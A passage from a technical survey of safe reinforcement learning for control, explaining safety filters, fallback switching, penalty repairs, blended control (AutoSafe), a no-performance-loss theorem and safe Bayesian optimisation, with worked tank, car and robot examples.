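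In the tank example, suppose the operator wants the tank to fill, so a rate of 0 is worth 4 points and a rate of 0.05 is worth 5, with points rising linearly in between. The learner's proposals have a standard deviation of 0.01. The table gives the expected gradient with respect to their mean, in points per unit of rate.

| Mean proposal | Projection | Replacement by the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Well below 0.05 | +20 | +20 |
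| Exactly 0.05 | +10 | −30 |
| Well above 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

With projection, the gradient fades as proposals enter the rejected range, whereas with replacement it reverses sharply at the boundary, because a slightly higher proposal could lose a whole point. A batch of records from states on both sides of the boundary will therefore contain conflicting updates. The reversal also depends on how much the policy explores. With a standard deviation of 0.05, the gradient at the boundary is about +2, so the policy would move into the range that the fallback rejects.

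Cao and colleagues tested hard switching on a simulated cart and pole. The fallback always returned the cart to position 0, while the learner's target was 0, 0.1 or 0.2 metres. As the distance between the two goals increased, the critic's error grew rapidly and performance fell. With targets of 0.1 and 0.2 metres, the intervention rate dropped at first but stopped falling after about 20,000 steps. A controller that blended the two actions smoothly did not have this problem.

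The researchers attribute the stalled learning to the critic extrapolating beyond its data. This is plausible, but the test does not isolate the effect of abrupt overrides, because the blended controller also started to correct earlier, reduced exploration near the boundary and learned how strongly to intervene. Any of these differences could have helped.

Their wider results also show that a filter can improve learning overall. On the basic cart-and-pole task, hard switching reduced the average return from 478.6 to 384.5 and made the results vary much more between training runs. On a simulated four-legged robot, however, the same kind of filter raised the return from 601.5 to 1,880.5 and cut the average number of safety violations from 1,895.6 to 0.2. A robot that keeps falling over gathers little useful experience, so preventing falls can help learning more than the distorted update harms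 it.

### Chattering and long periods under the fallback

Rapid alternation between learner and fallback, which engineers call chattering, also affects what the learner records. Suppose the monitor checks each tenth-of-a-second tick and rejects any action that would raise the tank's level above 0.95. The learner always proposes filling at 0.20 per second, and the fallback drains at the same rate. At a level of 0.94, the monitor rejects the proposal and the fallback lowers the level to 0.92. At that level, the monitor accepts the same proposal, the level returns to 0.94, and the cycle repeats.

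If the learner stores its proposals, a proposal of 0.20 fills the tank in half its records and drains it in the other half. The two states differ by only 0.02. An exact critic could represent this, but a neural network tends to blur such a sharp change, and a level sensor with an error of 0.02 would make the two states indistinguishable. Meanwhile, the buffer fills with nearly identical records from one small part of the plant's range.

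The stricter return condition in *Neural Simplex Architecture* prevents this alternation by keeping the fallback in control for longer. But if the learner credits all the reward that follows to its rejected action, its records mostly reflect how well the fallback performs.

*Neural Simplex Architecture* deals with this by running the learner in shadow mode. While the fallback is in control, the learner still proposes an action at every tick. A model simulates the plant for one step under that action, and the learner stores the proposal with the simulated next state and reward. Proposals of 0.20 and 0.30 would lead to different next states, so the learner can tell them apart, provided that their rewards also differ. If every unrecoverable proposal receives the same fixed penalty, their rewards are identical again.

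The simulated steps don't form a continuous run, because the real plant follows the fallback between them. On-policy algorithms such as TRPO need whole runs from the current policy, so learning from these steps requires an off-policy algorithm such as DDPG. Using simulated steps also makes the learner depend on the model. If a worn pump delivers less than the model assumes, the records from shadow mode will overstate its output, and the learner can correct this error only with data from periods when it controls the real pump.

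## Repairing the update, and when filtering costs no performance

When a filter corrects proposals of 0.20 and 0.30 to the same executed rate, the learner gets no information about which was closer to being safe. Researchers have tried to restore that information by penalizing corrections, adding a term to the policy update, reshaping the filter, or blending the learner's action with the fallback's. A theorem also gives conditions under which a filter does not reduce performance, even without these repairs.

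### Charging for the correction

The most common repair subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the filter intervenes. Markgraf and colleagues use a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the proposed action $a^L$ and the executed action $a$:

$$h = w\,\lVert a^L - a \rVert^2 .$$

The designer chooses the weight $w$. In the tank example, the filter permits a rate of at most 0.05 when the level is 0.9. With a weight of 1, the penalty is $0.15^2 = 0.0225$ points for a proposal of 0.20 and $0.25^2 = 0.0625$ for a proposal of 0.30. Both proposals still have the same effect on the tank, but their rewards now differ. The penalty adds a slope of −0.30 to the reward at the first proposal and −0.50 at the second, so the policy shifts back towards the permitted range, and shifts faster the further away it is.

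A fixed penalty for every intervention would mark rejected proposals as worse than safe ones but would not rank them against each other. Markgraf and colleagues cite an earlier study by Markgraf and Althoff in which proportional penalties often gave better results than fixed penalties or none. They add that Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2025) confirmed this in experiments with real quadrotors. Oh and colleagues cite the same quadrotor work as evidence that filtering during training speeds up learning by preventing violations. Hardware results are useful here because noise and delay can trigger corrections that would not occur in a simulation without them.

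The penalty's weight should be scaled to the size of the rewards. Suppose the operator wants the tank to fill, so that a rate of 0 is worth 4 points and a rate of 0.05 is worth 5. If the critic misjudges the 5 points by 1 per cent, its error is 0.05 points, more than twice the penalty for proposing 0.20. A weight of 100 would raise that penalty to 2.25 points, far more than the critic's error.

However, a large weight can reduce performance, because the learner now maximises reward minus penalties instead of reward alone. A policy that can propose exactly the best safe action is unaffected, because it never incurs a penalty and its best achievable total stays the same. But a policy that explores can't place its proposals that precisely, so it learns to keep its distance from a limit that the filter would enforce anyway. If its proposals have a standard deviation of 0.05 and each extra unit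 of rate up to the limit is worth 20 points, then with a weight of 1,000 the best mean proposal is about 0.016, and the tank fills at an average rate of only about 0.009.

The penalty also affects which states the learner steers towards. At a level of 0.6, the permitted rate is 0.20, which random variation in the proposals rarely exceeds, but at 0.9 the same variation often exceeds the permitted rate. A penalised learner may therefore avoid future corrections by keeping the tank lower than the operator wants. That could be a sensible precaution if the plant model is uncertain, but the designer should choose it deliberately.

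### Adding the missing direction to the policy update

A penalty in the reward works if the learner treats the filter as part of the environment. It doesn't solve the problem if the filter is the last layer of the policy, because the update still passes through the projection's Jacobian, which removes changes perpendicular to the safety boundary. In that case, researchers instead add a second term that bypasses the Jacobian.

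The simplest version, which Markgraf and colleagues call a per-sample loss, directly penalizes the squared correction to the policy's current proposal. For the two pumps whose combined rate must not exceed 0.05, the filter corrects a proposal of $(0.20, 0.15)$ to $(0.05, 0)$. The slope of the added loss is $2w(0.15, 0.15)$, so it lowers both proposed rates by the same amount, which is exactly the change that the Jacobian removes.

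This loss can bring a proposal to the boundary but not beyond it. Suppose the best rate for a single tank is 0, the policy proposes 0.20, and each update closes a fifth of the distance to the boundary at 0.05. The distance falls from 0.15 to 0.12, then to 0.096, and keeps shrinking without reaching zero. While the proposal remains outside, the Jacobian is zero, so the policy gets no information that an even lower rate would be better. The loss also measures only the correction at the current step, not what happens later.

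Markgraf and colleagues therefore propose a penalty critic, a separate neural network that estimates all the penalties to come. After each step, it moves its estimate $q^{\text{pen}}(s,a^L)$ towards

$$h + \gamma\, q^{\text{pen}}(s', a'^L),$$

where $a'^L$ is the policy's proposal in the next state. The policy update becomes

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s)\,\Big(\nabla_{a^L}\Phi(s,a^L)\;\nabla_a q^P(s,a) \;-\; \nabla_{a^L}\, q^{\text{pen}}(s,a^L)\Big)\Big].$$

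The first part is the original update through the filter, and the second pushes the proposal towards fewer and smaller future corrections. An action just inside the boundary may still lead to a state where the filter intervenes, so the penalty critic can have a slope inside the boundary too. In an illustration with a single fixed state, the per-sample loss moved the policy to the boundary, while the penalty critic moved it inside.

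### How much the penalties helped

Markgraf and colleagues tested these repairs on the pendulum, drone, obstacle course and building energy system they had used to compare the two ways of including the filter. They tried weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2 and trained each version seven times. Both repairs solved the convergence problems that TD3 had with the filter in the policy and improved its final performance on all four tasks. The penalty critic did better on all but the obstacle course, where the per-sample loss did better.

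The difference probably depends on where the best action lies. The pendulum and drone had to return to a balanced position well inside the safe set, so a repair that moves the policy inside the boundary has an advantage. On the obstacle course, the shortest route passes close to the obstacles, and the best safe action usually lies on the boundary.

For TD3, at least one of the two repaired versions always matched or beat the simpler approach of keeping the filter in the environment and penalising the reward. This comparison somewhat favours repair, because there were two repaired versions to choose from and each could use its best weight. Repair also takes more computing time, and the difference is largest on the drone and energy system, where the projection problem is most complicated. For a learner that updates on board a machine, the penalised reward seems the better starting point.

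For A2C, the penalty critic and the penalised reward are equivalent. They improved performance substantially on the pendulum and drone and slightly on the energy system. On the obstacle course, all the repairs slightly reduced performance. The unmodified learner already did well there, and a penalty discourages the actions near the boundary that the task rewards.

The best weight also varied. On the drone, only the higher weights made the penalty critic learn stably and led to fewer interventions, while the obstacle course needed a low weight. On the pendulum, large reward penalties could seriously harm performance. An engineer can find a good weight by training several times in simulation, but an online learner on a real plant may not get a second attempt.

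The earlier benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues, where replacement did best on average and penalties helped, tested the five algorithms on balancing a simulated pendulum and stabilising the drone. All three corrections kept both plants safe. The ranking is encouraging for Simplex designs, which already replace actions, but both tasks reward the learner for keeping the plant near a balanced position. Safety and performance therefore favour similar actions, as they did on the tasks where penalties helped A2C most. The benchmark is weaker evidence about tasks such as racing or filling a tank quickly, where the best action is often at the limit of what the filter permits.

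### Differentiating through the filter and the plant

The methods so far estimate the value of an action from recorded experience. If engineers have a differentiable simulator, meaning one that can calculate how its outputs change with its inputs, the learner can calculate the slope of the reward directly. Walter, Markgraf and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, developed filters for this kind of learning. For one step, the slope with respect to the proposal is

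$$\frac{\partial r}{\partial a^L} = \left(\frac{\partial r}{\partial a} + \frac{\partial r}{\partial s'}\,\frac{\partial s'}{\partial a}\right)\frac{\partial a}{\partial a^L}.$$

The bracket combines the action's direct effect on the reward with its effect through the next state. The last factor is the filter's Jacobian.

Suppose the tank is at 0.9, the reward is $-(x'-0.9)^2$, where $x'$ is the level after a tenth of a second, and the filter reduces a proposed rate of 0.20 to 0.05. The level rises to 0.905, and the bracket equals $-2 \times 0.005 \times 0.1 = -0.001$. The negative value correctly indicates that a lower rate would be better, and the simulator can compute it without trying one. But projection multiplies this value by zero, as it did with an ordinary critic.

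One remedy is to change the shape of the filter. Walter and colleagues adapt two existing designs, projection onto the boundary and the ray mask. The ray mask extends the rescaling used in continuous masking to more general shapes. In the earlier example of continuous masking, the filter divided every proposed rate by four. It would also execute a proposal of 0.20 as 0.05, but its derivative is one quarter instead of zero. The learner then receives a slope of −0.00025, which is small but has the correct sign.

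The drawback is that rescaling also changes safe proposals. Walter and colleagues consider it desirable for a filter to preserve every direction of the learning signal, which rescaling does, and to intervene as little as possible, which projection does. They also modify the derivative that the learner uses for the filter, which can restore a learning signal without changing the action that reaches the plant.

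In simulations of three control tasks, the filtered learners performed as well as or better than both training without a filter and filtered methods that learn from samples. This is good evidence that a filter need not harm this kind of training. It is weaker evidence about learning on a running machine, because the slopes come from the simulator and are only as accurate as its model of the plant. Even an accurate simulator can give misleading slopes where the plant makes or breaks contact with something, since a tiny change in the action may then have a large effect. The slopes may also vanish or become enormous over long periods, so some algorithms calculate them over a short horizon and use a critic to estimate the rest.

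### Blending the learner with the fallback

The Simplex switch gives all the authority to one controller at a time. AutoSafe, which Cao and colleagues propose, instead mixes the learner's action with the fallback's action $\beta(s)$:

$$a = (1-\lambda)\,a^L + \lambda\,\beta(s), \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1 .$$

$\lambda$ is close to 0 far from the boundary, where the learner has almost full control, and rises to 1 at the boundary, where the fallback takes over. In between, a change in the proposed action still changes the executed action, scaled by $1-\lambda$, so the policy still receives a learning signal, but a weaker one.

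Blending also reduces exploration where a mistake would be dangerous. If the learner's proposals have variance $\Sigma$, the executed actions have variance $(1-\lambda)^2\Sigma$, which is a quarter of the original when $\lambda = 0.5$. Suppose the tank's learner proposes rates with a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and the fallback's rate is 0. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the executed rates have a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.025.

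These rates are less variable, but at a level of 0.9 most of them are still unsafe. A mixture of a safe action and an unsafe one is not necessarily safe, so the method needs a rule for choosing $\lambda$. Cao and colleagues start from a limit on the probability of an unsafe action. Let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ be the mean and standard deviation of the safety margin of the learner's proposals, and $\mu_F$ the margin of the fallback's action. If the margin changes linearly with the action, the smallest sufficient weight, when the learner needs any correction, is

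$$\lambda^* = \frac{b\,\sigma - \mu}{\mu_F - \mu + b\,\sigma},$$

where $b$ depends on the accepted risk and is about 1.645 for 5 per cent. Suppose the tank's learner proposes a mean rate of 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.05. Its average margin is −0.05, and the fallback's margin is 0.05. The formula gives a weight of about 0.73, which reduces the mean to 0.027 and the standard deviation to 0.014. Only 5 per cent of the executed rates then exceed 0.05.

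Because $\sigma$ is hard to estimate reliably during learning, AutoSafe doesn't use this formula in operation. It uses a curve with a similar shape:

$$\lambda = \frac{e^{p(1-\rho)} - 1}{e^{p} - 1} .$$

$\rho$ measures how far the plant is from the boundary of the recoverable region, from 0 at the boundary to 1 well inside. The parameter $p$ sets how late the fallback begins to intervene. Halfway to the boundary, at $\rho = 0.5$, the fallback has a weight of 0.38 if $p = 1$ and almost none if $p = 25$. At $\rho = 0.1$, its weight is 0.85 if $p = 1$ and 0.08 if $p = 25$. The 5 per cent limit doesn't apply to this curve. The firm safeguard is a hard trigger that sets $\lambda$ to 1 if the monitor detects an imminent violation. AutoSafe therefore still contains a switch, but the fallback usually has most of the control before the switch acts.

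The learner adjusts $p$ between 1 and 25, along with the rest of the policy, to earn more reward. In the cart-and-pole experiment where the learner and fallback had different target positions, $p$ rose as the targets moved apart, which reduced the fallback's influence. This is useful when the fallback is overcautious, but it also gives the learner partial control over the limit on its own authority. In a sandbox, the trusted side would have to calculate $\lambda$, enforce the permitted range of $p$ and keep the hard trigger out of the learner's reach.

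Cao and colleagues compared AutoSafe with other methods on four simulated tasks. All the methods used soft actor-critic (SAC) or a modified version of it. SAC is an off-policy algorithm that rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied as well as for doing the task. The table gives the average return over five random seeds, followed by the average number of safety violations.

| Task | No filter | Hard switching | Barrier-function filter | AutoSafe |
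|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 478.6 / 74.4 | 384.5 / 0 | 448.2 / 43.8 | 477.7 / 0 |
| Blood glucose | −155.0 / 24.4 | −124.0 / 0 | −143.4 / 13.4 | −131.2 / 0 |
| Quadrotor | 0.6 / 2,437.2 | 17.5 / 50.0 | 132.4 / 876.6 | 740.8 / 0 |
| Four-legged robot | 601.5 / 1,895.6 | 1,880.5 / 0.2 | 12.9 / 17,502.0 | 2,015.2 / 0 |

AutoSafe's clearest advantage was on the quadrotor, where every other method earned less than a fifth of its return. On blood glucose, hard switching did slightly better than AutoSafe. On the four-legged robot, the difference in return between the two was small compared with the variation between training runs.

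The barrier-function results probably don't measure projection fairly. Cao and colleagues built the barriers directly from the limits on the state. For limits on position or angle, this has the same flaw as using a car's distance to a wall as its barrier function. A better barrier might have performed very differently.

Hard switching used the same fallback and the same estimate of the recoverable region as AutoSafe, but it had violations on the quadrotor. It would have had none if the estimate and the switch had worked as the theory requires. The region came from a linear model, and the monitor checked the current state instead of predicting the next one. AutoSafe's lack of violations therefore shows that it stayed away from the states where these approximations fail, but doesn't prove that it always would.

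Cao and colleagues also trained AutoSafe on a physical cart and pole. A Raspberry Pi, a small inexpensive computer, ran the controller 50 times a second, while a workstation calculated the learning updates and periodically sent new parameters. In three runs, the learner operated safely, its performance improved, and $\lambda$ fell as it relied less on the fallback. This shows online learning on real hardware, though the machine was small and its fallback was well understood. The researchers acknowledge that a poor plant model may limit exploration and performance, and that moving obstacles or other changing constraints may require the monitor and fallback to adapt too.

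### When a filter costs no performance

All these repairs assume that the filter has made learning harder. Oh and colleagues prove that the filter doesn't lower the best performance a learner can eventually reach, provided that it is perfect and stays in place after training.

A perfect filter $\Phi$, like the exact reachability filter described earlier, turns every proposal into an action that keeps the plant in the largest safe set, and leaves every safe proposal unchanged.

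The proof compares two problems. In one, the learner may choose only safe actions. In the other, it may propose anything, and the filter corrects the proposal. If $V$ is the value of the next state, the best total in the two problems is the same:

$$\max_{a^L \in \mathcal{A}} \Big[ r\big(s,\Phi(s,a^L)\big) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,V(s') \Big] \;=\; \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)} \Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,V(s') \Big].$$

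On the left, the filter turns every proposal into a safe action, and the learner can obtain any safe action by proposing it. The same executed actions are therefore available on both sides. Because this equality holds in every state and $\gamma$ is below 1, the two problems have the same optimal values.

Suppose the tank's five possible rates are −0.10, 0, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, and the operator wants the level to stay at 0.9. The first three rates are safe and are worth 0, 10 and 7.5 points. Under projection, the five proposals are worth 0, 10, 7.5, 7.5 and 7.5 points. If a fallback rate of 0 replaces unsafe proposals instead, they are worth 0, 10, 7.5, 10 and 10. The best result is 10 points in each case, because action aliasing changes how many proposals lead to a result but not which results are possible.

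The theorem has three parts. First, the plant stays in the safe set throughout training, whatever the learner does. Second, a learning algorithm that converges on every ordinary problem with fixed dynamics and bounded rewards also converges when the filter is part of the environment. Third, if the learner comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return in the filtered environment, the learner and filter together come within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe return on the plant.

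These results need several assumptions:

- A perfect filter exists and never changes.
- Every training run starts in the largest safe set.
- The plant's dynamics and the rewards stay the same over time, and the rewards have finite limits.
- The algorithm still meets its own conditions for convergence, such as trying enough different actions, when the filter is present.

The difficulties with the update matter for the last assumption. Convergence proofs exist for some algorithms that store values in a table and some idealised actor-critic methods. The theorem extends those proofs to the filtered environment, but it doesn't prove convergence for a neural network that had no such proof already. When a deterministic policy gets stuck because an accurate critic is flat beyond the boundary, a better safe policy still exists, but the learner fails to find it. Penalties and other repairs can help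 with that failure.

The theorem also concerns only the eventual result, not how long the learner takes to reach it. A policy trained in a simulator may have millions of steps to spare, but an online learner earns its reward while it learns, so the operator benefits from a repair that lets it reach the same final performance in half the time.

Training with the filter in place matters too. If the shortest route to a goal leads through a gap that the filter blocks, a robot that trained without the filter may have learned to drive straight at the gap. Once someone adds the filter, the robot will keep trying and make no progress. A robot that trained with the filter meets the same obstruction during training and can learn to go around it. Walter and colleagues give this as a reason to use filters even when training in simulation, where a collision does no damage.

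### Testing the theorem in simulation

Oh and colleagues tested their approach on a small robot car with two motor-driven wheels in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks for safe reinforcement learning. In the Goal task, the car had to reach a fixed position without hitting four pillars or crossing a square wall. In the Circle task, it had to drive along a circle as fast as possible while staying inside the wall. The learner received 72 measurements in the first task and 40 in the second, both far too many for a reachability grid.

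The researchers therefore used reinforcement learning to train a neural fallback and a neural estimate of each state's safety, and built two filters from them. The value-based filter used the estimate to decide whether an action was safe. The rollout-based filter simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback, and accepted the action if the car slowed almost to a standstill without a failure. Standing still is permanently safe in these tasks, so this check is valid even if the neural networks are inaccurate. If a poor fallback fails to stop the car in the simulation, the filter rejects the action.

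The task policies learned with SAC. For comparison, Oh and colleagues trained SAC without a filter, ending each run at the first violation. They also trained constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which tries to keep expected violations within a set limit. Each method used five random seeds and trained for 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

The rollout-based filter had no violations in any run on either task. The value-based filter had some, because of errors in its neural estimate, but fewer than either method without a filter. On Goal, both filtered learners finished with about the same return as unfiltered SAC. CPO had a much lower return within the step limit and caught up only with longer training. On Circle, the learner with the rollout-based filter improved fastest and reached the highest return, even compared with CPO trained to convergence.

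The theorem shows only that a perfect filter won't lower the best safe return, so it doesn't explain a return above the unfiltered baseline. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter kept the learner from wasting time on unsafe actions. On Circle, driving fast often leads the car into the wall, and each collision ended an unfiltered run. On Goal, the car could often take the shortest route without meeting an obstacle, so the filter made less difference.

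The results fit the theorem, but they don't test its most demanding assumptions. The filter needed two million steps of training in the simulator, 20 times as many as the Goal policy and 13 times as many as the Circle policy. The violation counts cover only the training of the task policies. For a real plant, engineers would need a simulator good enough to train the filter in before the online learner started.

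The rollout-based filter also predicted the car's behaviour using the same simulator the car was driving in, so its predictions had none of the errors that worn tyres, delays or an uneven floor would cause on a real car. The zeros show that the check works when the model is right, but not how often it would fail when the model is slightly wrong.

For the value-based filter, the researchers tried several safety thresholds and chose the one with the highest return and fewest violations. That is reasonable in a benchmark, but on a real machine, testing thresholds this way would risk the very crashes the filter is meant to prevent.

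### Filters that are too cautious

A real filter usually blocks some safe actions. By the same argument, the learner can still achieve the best return among the actions the filter allows, provided that those actions keep the plant within the filter's own safe region. The remaining loss is the difference between that return and the best safe return.

Suppose the operator wants to fill the tank, but the filter permits a rate of only 0.02 at a level of 0.9 because it must account for a large unmeasured inflow. The learner can then earn only 4.4 points per step instead of 5. No penalty, critic or smoother update can recover the other 0.6, because the filter would correct any higher rate the learner proposed. To recover it, the operator would need a more accurate model or a better fallback.

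The performance loss can be much larger when the filter blocks a whole way of doing the task. The rover that had to keep its distance in every direction could never return control to its learner in a corridor narrower than about 1.8 metres, so training the learner for longer wouldn't help there. It therefore helps to measure how much freedom the filter leaves the learner before trying to improve the learning algorithm.

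### Why the pendulum policies failed

The theorem does not contradict the failure of the pendulum policies that trained on the fallback's actions in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, because that experiment tested the policies without a filter, whereas Oh and colleagues prove a result about the policy and the filter together.

In the tank example with a fallback rate of 0, always proposing 0.20 is an optimal policy while the filter is present. It earns all 10 points only because the fallback sets the correct rate each time. Without the filter, the same policy would make the tank overflow. Training did not correct this because proposing 0 would have earned no more points than proposing 0.20.

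The failed pendulum policies also trained on different data from what the theorem assumes. In the theorem's filtered environment, the learner records its own proposed action with the reward and next state that followed, but these policies trained on the fallback's action. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that they would have performed well, even with the filter in place.

This affects how much effort an operator should put into teaching the learner to stay safe by itself. If the filter is permanent and reliable, a policy that sometimes proposes unsafe actions may be acceptable. But a learner that constantly depends on corrections is often near the boundary, where a small modelling error matters most. Moderate penalties are therefore worth using, even if they reduce reward slightly, because they make the plant's safety depend less often on the model being exactly right.

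### Plants that change

The assumption of a fixed plant is the hardest to reconcile with online learning. Adaptive control exists because plants change, and a change can undermine both safety and performance.

A filter that is perfect for a car on dry asphalt permits unsafe actions on a wet road, where the car in the earlier example needs 27 metres more to stop. If the engineer built the filter for the wet road from the start, it would prevent collisions in both conditions, but it would reduce performance on a dry day by keeping the car 27 metres further from an obstacle than necessary.

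The learner's own knowledge also becomes outdated. At ten steps a second, a replay buffer of 100,000 transitions covers nearly three hours. If a pump deteriorates noticeably in that time, each update mixes data from before and after the change. The critic may settle on values that are correct for neither condition, and the pump may have changed again by the time the old records have left the buffer.

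If sensors can measure the change, engineers can sometimes restore the theorem's assumptions by adding the changing quantity to the state. An aircraft's behaviour depends on its mass, which falls as it burns fuel, but the relationship between mass, action and response can stay the same. A learner and filter that both receive the mass can treat the lighter aircraft as the same plant in a different state. A patient's changing response to insulin is harder to add because no sensor measures it directly. The learner has to infer it from how glucose responds to past doses, and until the learner has enough data, the filter has to allow for every response that is still plausible.

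## Keeping exploration within bounds while the model is uncertain

The learner's data can improve the filter's model of the plant, and a better model lets the filter permit more actions. But the most useful data often lie near or beyond the filter's current limits.

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second, and engineers know only that its maximum deceleration is between 3 and 5 metres per second squared. The filter has to use the lower figure, so it keeps the car 67 metres from an obstacle when 40 might be enough. The car can brake at 1 metre per second squared whichever figure is right, so always braking that gently will never narrow the range. One hard stop would reveal the limit, and it would be safe on an empty road. Other tests are dangerous anywhere, such as finding the insulin dose at which a patient's glucose falls too low.

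### How a filter can starve the model of data

In adaptive control, persistent excitation is the requirement that the inputs keep varying enough to identify every unknown parameter. Suppose the tank's level changes at the rate

$$y = \theta_1 u + \theta_2 ,$$

where $u$ is the commanded rate, $\theta_1$ is the fraction of it that the pump delivers, and $\theta_2$ is an unmeasured inflow or leak. Each tick contributes a vector $\omega_k = (u_k, 1)$. The inputs are persistently exciting if there is a window of $N$ ticks and a constant $c > 0$ such that

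$$\sum_{i=k}^{k+N-1} \omega_i\, \omega_i^{\top} \ \succeq\ c\, I \quad \text{for every } k .$$

This means that every window of $N$ ticks contains at least a minimum amount of information about every combination of the parameters.

A filter can break this condition. Suppose it caps the commanded rate at 0.05 and the learner's command is always higher, so the pump receives the same command at every tick. The level rises at 0.03 per second. Perhaps the pump delivers 80 per cent of the command and the tank leaks 0.01, or it delivers all of it and the leak is 0.02, or it delivers 60 per cent and nothing leaks. At a command of 0.20, the level would rise at 0.15, 0.18 or 0.12 per second respectively. More measurements at 0.05 can't distinguish these cases, so the filter never receives the data needed to raise the cap.

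Alternating between two rates identifies both parameters, and the information about the pump grows with the square of the difference between the rates. If the filter halves the variation in the action, the estimator needs four times as many measurements to reach the same precision. Blending the learner's action with a fallback's, as AutoSafe does, also increases the number of measurements needed.

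An adaptive controller can track well without the true parameters, so good tracking is weak evidence that a model is accurate enough for a filter, which must predict the effects of actions the controller has not yet used. The learner can restore some excitation within the cap by alternating between 0 and 0.05. The estimator must then record the executed rates, even if the policy update uses the proposed ones.

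### Enlarging a safe set one trial at a time

SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues published in 2015, is an algorithm for gathering data near a limit without crossing it. It tunes a controller's settings over a series of trials, starting from at least one setting that engineers know to be safe. The survey *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (2021) describes SafeOpt as the first algorithm of its type and notes that it allows no failures during the search.

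The algorithm models the unknown part with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a best estimate (the mean) and an uncertainty (the standard deviation) for every setting. The uncertainty is small near settings already tried on the plant and grows with distance from them. In each round, the algorithm computes a pessimistic bound for every candidate setting and keeps those whose bound is within the safety limit. It tries one of these on the plant and adds the result to the model, which usually makes more settings acceptable.

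Suppose the tank's controller has a gain that determines how hard it fills the tank. A higher gain is faster but makes the level overshoot further, and the peak must stay below 1. Before any trials, the model estimates a peak of 0.80 for every gain, with a standard deviation of 0.20. Engineers run the known safe gain of 1.0, and the level peaks at exactly 0.80. If measurement noise is negligible, the standard deviation at a gain $g$ becomes

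$$\sigma(g) = 0.20\,\sqrt{1 - k^2}, \qquad k = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{(g-1)^2}{2\ell^2}\Big).$$

The length scale $\ell$, here 1, sets how far the result of one trial carries over to other gains. The algorithm accepts a gain if the mean plus two standard deviations is below 1.

At a gain of 1.5, the mean is 0.80 and the standard deviation is 0.094, so the bound is $0.80 + 2 \times 0.094 = 0.988$ and the algorithm accepts the gain. At 1.6 the mean is still 0.80, but the standard deviation is 0.110 and the bound is 1.02, so the algorithm rejects that gain. The plant then runs at 1.5, and the level peaks at 0.86. The table gives the mean, the standard deviation and the bound after each trial.

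| Gain | After the trial at 1.0 | After the trial at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.80, 0.094, **0.99** | 0.86, 0, **0.86** |
| 1.6 | 0.80, 0.110, **1.02** | 0.87, 0.008, **0.89** |
| 1.9 | 0.80, 0.149, **1.10** | 0.89, 0.044, **0.98** |
| 2.0 | 0.80, 0.159, **1.12** | 0.89, 0.059, **1.01** |

The second trial raises the highest acceptable gain from about 1.53 to 1.96. If the level had peaked at 0.98 instead, the limit would have risen only to about 1.54.

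The number of standard deviations in the bound sets the level of risk, and *Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation* (2023) suggests using it to assess how safe each setting is. Some versions also use a Lipschitz constant $L$, the steepest rate at which the safety margin can change between settings. In *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016), a new setting is safe if it is close enough to an old one that even the steepest change would not use up the old one's margin. The margin at a gain of 1.5 is 0.14, so with $L = 0.4$, every gain up to 1.85 would be safe.

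### Choosing the next trial, and regions out of reach

SafeOpt chooses from safe settings that might be the best and safe settings that might enlarge the safe set. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) applies this to a quadrotor's controller and picks the setting with the most uncertain performance across both groups.

Neither expanding the safe set nor searching for the best setting within it is enough alone. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) shows that a rule for pure exploration keeps sampling at the border of the safe set. Even when the set can't grow any further, the rule keeps reducing uncertainty at the border before it samples the interior. A rule that only looks for the best setting in the current safe set stops expanding the set once the best setting no longer seems to lie near the border, even if a better one lies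 beyond it. The paper's method alternates between the two.

*Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) uses two separate stages, first enlarging the safe region and then optimising inside it. This is simple for a fixed plant. If the plant keeps changing, the first stage has to be repeated from time to time, and the operator gets little benefit while that stage runs.

An algorithm may also be unable to reach a safe region if unsafe settings separate it from the starting point. Suppose gains up to 2.2 are safe, gains between 2.2 and 3 make the tank overflow, and gains above 3 are safe again. An algorithm that starts at 1.0 and moves outwards through safe settings will stop at 2.2, even if the best gain is 3.5. *BOATS* (2024), a study of active control for thermoacoustic systems, notes this limitation of SafeOpt. More data won't remove the limitation, but an engineer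 who has independent evidence that a gain of 3.5 is safe can add that gain as a second starting point.

### Exploring the plant's states

SafeOpt evaluates one setting per trial. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) points out that such methods produce policies for one task and require someone to reset the system between trials. The paper's method learns about the plant's dynamics and enlarges the set of states from which the policy can recover.

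One approach uses a Lyapunov function $v(s)$, which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, like height above the bottom of a bowl. If every step from states below a certain height $c$ leads downhill, the plant stays below $c$ and eventually reaches the target. The states below $c$ then form a region of attraction.

Because the model is uncertain, the downhill test uses a pessimistic prediction. Let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ be the mean and standard deviation of the predicted next state. The test is

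$$v(\mu) + L_v\, \beta\, \sigma \ <\ v(s) - L_{\Delta v}\, \tau .$$

$L_v$ is the steepest slope of $v$, and $\beta$ sets the confidence level. A computer can check only a grid of states, so the last term leaves a margin for the states in between. The largest distance from any state to its nearest grid point is $\tau$.

Suppose $v(s) = s^2$ and the current state is 1, so its height is 1. The model predicts a next state of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.05. With $L_v = 2$ and $\beta = 2$, the pessimistic height is $0.64 + 0.20 = 0.84$. If the grid margin is 0.06, the pessimistic height must be below $1 - 0.06 = 0.94$, so the state passes. With a standard deviation of 0.08 and the same mean prediction, the pessimistic height would be 0.96 and the state would fail.

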